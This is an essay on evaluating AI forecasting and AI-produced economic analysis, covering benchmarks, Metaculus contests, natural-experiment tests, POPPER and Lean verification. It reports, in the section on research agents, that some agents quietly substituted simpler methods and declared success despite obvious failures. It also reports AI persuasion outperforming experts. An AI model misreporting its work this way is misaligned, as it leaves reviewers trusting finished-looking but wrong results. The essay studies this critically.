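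The superforecasters had also made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline stayed fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself says its estimate grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

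Many of the market questions come with a price that forecasters can copy. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any forecaster had beaten that price. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so their near tie may be due in good part to information that both received from the market.

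Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between bots and a team of its best human forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, the humans led in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and three of the leads were statistically significant. Several claims that AI has matched human forecasters are doubtful, according to the synthesis, because they came from backtests, where lookahead bias can inflate a model's accuracy.

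The humans also won the early 2026 contest, in which Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. The leading bots were hard to rank. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* gives their average scores as 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. If two bots' errors were independent, the confidence interval for the difference between their scores would extend about 6 points either way, which is more than the 5.7 points separating the highest and lowest of these scores.

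On 5 September an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches.

The newspaper also reports that an AI developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is some evidence of skill, but Kalshi has many traders, and this was the sixth-best return in its history. If 100,000 people each started with $35 and repeatedly bet everything they had at fair odds, about two would reach $1.94 million by luck.

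Together, the contests make it likely that the best AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions. They provide less evidence about longer horizons. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Comparisons with specialists are even rarer. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, but the experts' forecasts cover only six events.

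### Would its advice work?

A government choosing a policy needs to know what each option would lead to. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions ("if A happens, how likely is B?"), and that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

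Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead people about causes. A model could be right that a recession is likely if the Federal Reserve makes an emergency rate cut, but, as in 2008, the cut wouldn't cause the recession.

Natural experiments provide a better test. Before a state raises its minimum wage, the model's developer could deposit a sealed prediction of the effect on jobs, and two years later economists could compare it with their estimate of the actual effect. Suppose two models' predictions always differ by 2 percentage points, and each natural experiment measures the effect with a standard error of 2 points. With the usual 5% false positive rate and 80% power, it would take about seven independent experiments to tell which model is more accurate.

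This works only if everyone agrees beforehand how to analyse the results. Holzmeister and colleagues found that allowing for analysts' choices typically makes the margin of error about four times as wide. With a margin that wide, the test would need about 100 experiments instead of seven. For example, a model that had predicted a 2% loss of jobs from California's fast-food minimum wage would be roughly right according to one study and wrong according to another.

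An AI system might also evaluate past policies instead of predicting new ones. A fair test would give AI systems and human economists the same observational data on a policy that a randomised trial had also studied, without showing them the trial's result. The result would have to be unpublished, because the AI might otherwise remember it. In 1986, Robert LaLonde compared economists' standard methods with a randomised trial of a US job-training programme, and found that the methods often missed the trial's result by a wide margin.

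Few good trials compare AI-written policy evaluations with human work, and the nearest evidence comes from machine learning. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four research projects that six AI agents tried to take from idea to paper. Three of the projects failed, and the fourth produced a paper that passed human and AI review at a conference that required AI first authors. When the planned method proved slow or difficult, the agents tended to replace it with a simpler one, and they sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. In a policy evaluation, an agent that replaced a difficult comparison group with a convenient one without saying so could produce a finished-looking report with the wrong answer, so reviewers would need to check the code as well as the text.

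### Right predictions from the wrong law

Researchers can test whether an AI finds true mechanisms by inventing a world whose laws they know. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) uses a set of such worlds called Synthetic Universes. Each familiar physical law has a "twisted twin", such as a version of gravity that weakens with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. An AI agent receives a table of measurements with neutral names and must propose a law. Chauhan then checks separately whether the proposed law predicts new data and whether it matches the law that generated the measurements.

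Chauhan planned 60 runs but attempted only 23, and 20 of those produced an answer that the software could fully check.

| | Right mechanism | Wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted well | 4 | 6 |
| Predicted badly | 3 | 7 |

Most of the six good predictions that relied on a wrong mechanism came from the drag experiment. Drag in the twisted world grew with speed to the power of 1.6. All five runs predicted well enough to pass, but only one found the right power. In one of the others, the agent chose ordinary linear drag because it was simpler, even though its own analysis pointed to a power of about 1.54.

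A wrong law can pass a test that stays near familiar conditions. Suppose a linear drag law and the true law both give a drag of 1 at a speed of 1. At a speed of 1.2, the linear law gives 1.2 and the true law gives 1.34, a difference that noise in the data could easily hide. At a speed of 10, they give 10 and about 40. An economic model tested only under 2% inflation could be wrong about 10% inflation in the same way.

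Gravity had the opposite result, since the agents found the right law in four of five runs but made good predictions in only one. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the agents' numbers grew over many orbits. Correct laws would therefore have failed a forecasting contest because their predictions were poor.

Only two of the completed runs used a familiar law, so the study can't show whether familiar laws misled the agent. It also used only one type of agent. In some runs the agent predicted well with the wrong mechanism, and in others it found the right mechanism but predicted poorly, but the counts are too small to estimate how often either happens. Trials like this are quick, but they can't establish that the real economy resembles the simulated one. The same limit applied to the transformer trained on artificial economies.

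A theory of the real world needs to predict real data that nobody has seen. Suppose an AI system proposes that recessions deepen mainly because firms can't renew loans that come due at a bad time, while loan dates don't matter in a rival theory. Economists could test this by linking tax and loan records that no one has linked before. If firms with loans due in October 2008 cut many more jobs than similar firms with loans due a year later, that would be strong evidence against the rival theory. The test might take months, provided the records exist and the theories' predictions differ enough. It would cover only the part of the AI's theory that concerns loans.

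### Automated attempts at refutation

Some AI systems already look for tests of this kind in existing data. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories. To test a claim such as "this gene regulates that immune signal", POPPER tries to refute its opposite, that the gene has no effect. One agent is given only the names and descriptions of the available data, and proposes a test of something that should be true if the gene has no effect. A second agent checks that the test is relevant, and a third runs it and reports a p-value.

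Running many tests and stopping at a good one would normally produce false discoveries. POPPER prevents this by converting each p-value into an e-value, which works like a gambler's winnings. Someone who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. POPPER likewise multiplies its e-values together and accepts the claim only if the product reaches 10, which limits false alarms to 10% however many tests it runs. In Huang and colleagues' worked example, the conversion is:

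e = 0.5 / √p

The first test had a p-value of 1, which converted to 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which converted to 5.3 and brought the product to 2.7. The third test produced no p-value and apparently counted as another 0.5. The fourth raised the product to 30.8.

POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of claims when Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that no real link remained, and 58% to 64% of the claims they treated as true. On one set of tasks, nine computational biologists had similar error rates but took almost ten times as long. Nine people are too few to rule out a real difference in accuracy.

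The error guarantee can fail under confounding, because it assumes that if the main claim is false, every tested association is absent. Shuffling removes every association, including those that come from confounders. With the vitamin D surveys, for example, POPPER could correctly reject "no association" and still be wrong that vitamin D prevents depression.

Huang and colleagues say POPPER could also direct new experiments, but they have used it only on existing datasets. Fa and Culjak praise it for making agents try to refute hypotheses, but object to this restriction. They want agents to design experiments for which rival explanations predict different results, and to treat conclusions as hypotheses until someone has run those experiments.

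### Four views of what holds progress back

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of data will slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. Today's models need huge numbers of examples, but AI systems that are good at AI research could invent methods that need as few examples as people do. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, an AI could learn from more than 300 years of experience in that job.

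That may be enough to learn what economists do. But in the time it took 1,000 economists to record a combined 300 years of work, the economy would produce only one or two new quarterly growth figures. Forethought's argument concerns data for training. A better learner could find patterns in old records that people have missed, but it couldn't recover a counterfactual that the records don't identify.

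Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of producing work with AI is falling towards zero, while checking it still takes scarce human time and experience. As a result, they expect companies to find it profitable to use unverified work. They also argue that having AI check AI gives false confidence because the systems share blind spots. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) supports their claim that work is easier to produce than to check. It describes one system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, and concludes that AI produces research faster than it can verify it.

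POPPER is a partial counterexample, since it matched human checkers on narrow tasks in much less time. In macroeconomics, a thousand extra economists could find coding errors and hidden assumptions in a model, but they couldn't test it against a recession that hasn't happened yet. Catalini and colleagues do count slow feedback among the obstacles to verification, and in macroeconomics it matters more than the shortage of reviewers.

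Sumner, in *The artificial macroeconomist*, doubts that a superintelligent economist would have much left to discover. He thinks the basic framework has been mostly settled for nearly 300 years. In this framework, changes in the value of money affect total spending, which affects output for a while because wages and prices adjust slowly, and real shocks such as wars and pandemics cause the remaining changes in output. He compares macroeconomics to noughts and crosses, at which a superintelligence can't beat a competent person.

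He adds that some questions have no precise answer. The effect of a tax cut on output depends on how the central bank responds, and is zero if the bank keeps total spending fixed. There is also no true rate of inflation since 1959, because nobody could buy a smartphone then at any price. But he thinks an AI might help choose a better target for monetary policy or read real-time data better than people can.

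If Sumner is right, a better model would be hard to recognise because its advantage would be small, and small advantages take the longest to detect. But he is confident partly because he cannot imagine a plausible alternative, and many geologists could have said the same about fixed continents. Economists who share a framework can also disagree widely about the size of effects, such as how much unemployment it takes to reduce inflation. His point about tax cuts is more useful as a rule for tests. A model can give a precise answer if the question specifies how the central bank would respond. Without that, even the discriminating experiment that Fa and Culjak want would have nothing definite to measure.

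Their own standard is the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. They expect AI systems with automated laboratories to close the gap eventually, but nobody can build a laboratory for recessions. A central bank must set an interest rate at its next meeting whether or not anyone has tested the theory behind it. If it ignores an AI model because it hasn't been tested by experiment, it will rely on older models that haven't been either.

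### Persuasion and proof

If a developer skipped the wait and had the model argue its case to leading economists, their agreement would be weak evidence that the model was better. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Neither task is the same as convincing an economist of a theory, but both results suggest that an AI's success in convincing people may owe a lot to its skill at persuasion.

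Experts' agreement with a claim is evidence for it only to the extent that they accept true claims more often than false ones. Suppose that, after hearing a colleague argue, economists accept 60% of true theories and 20% of false ones. If a theory starts with a 50% chance of being true, their acceptance raises that to 75%. Suppose instead that a very persuasive AI gets them to accept 90% of true theories and 80% of false ones. Their acceptance then raises the chance only to 53%.

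The model's explanations are still useful if they lead to something experts can check. The gold in the trade figures was a good explanation of GDPNow's error because anyone could look up Swiss exports. An explanation that only makes a forecast feel sensible adds little, since the agent that chose linear drag also had a sensible reason.

### Before acting on a model nobody can follow

Practitioners should decide what they will use the model for before judging whether it is better. A finance ministry deciding how much cash to hold in reserve needs accurate forecasts. It can ask for a record of the model's live forecasts on the ministry's own questions, compared with forecasts from its staff and a simple baseline. The developer should keep the model version unchanged during the test and file every forecast with an outsider, including those from versions that did badly. Otherwise the ministry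 may see only the luckiest of many attempts.

Before following the model's advice to change taxes, the ministry needs more than a forecasting record. It should also ask for sealed predictions of the effects of earlier policy changes, with the analysis agreed in advance, and for a statement of what result would count against the advice. Where it can, it should try the policy in randomly chosen places. A national interest rate can't be tested this way, so a central bank might begin with small, reversible changes, though these will reveal little about the effects of large ones.

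Software can check some of the reasoning. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, had AI agents write scientific arguments in Lean, a language in which a program verifies that each step follows from the last. People reviewed only the assumptions and conclusions. On four small problems, such as how fast a cup of coffee cools, they read at most 97 lines, while the arguments were up to 428 lines long.

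An economist could use Lean to confirm that a model's advice follows from an assumption, such as that firms change their prices once a year, but Lean can't establish that firms do so. Medvedev and colleagues point out that no amount of data can formally prove a general theory without further assumptions, which a person still has to judge.

The standard of proof for an AI model should also depend on what central banks would otherwise use. They already act on staff judgement that nobody can fully trace and on structural models with poor forecasting records, so demanding proof only from an AI model would be inconsistent. Asking for stronger evidence is reasonable when the model recommends something far outside past experience, such as an inflation target of 6%, because its record is then least informative, a mistake would do serious harm, and the central bank may not learn for years whether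 the advice was right.
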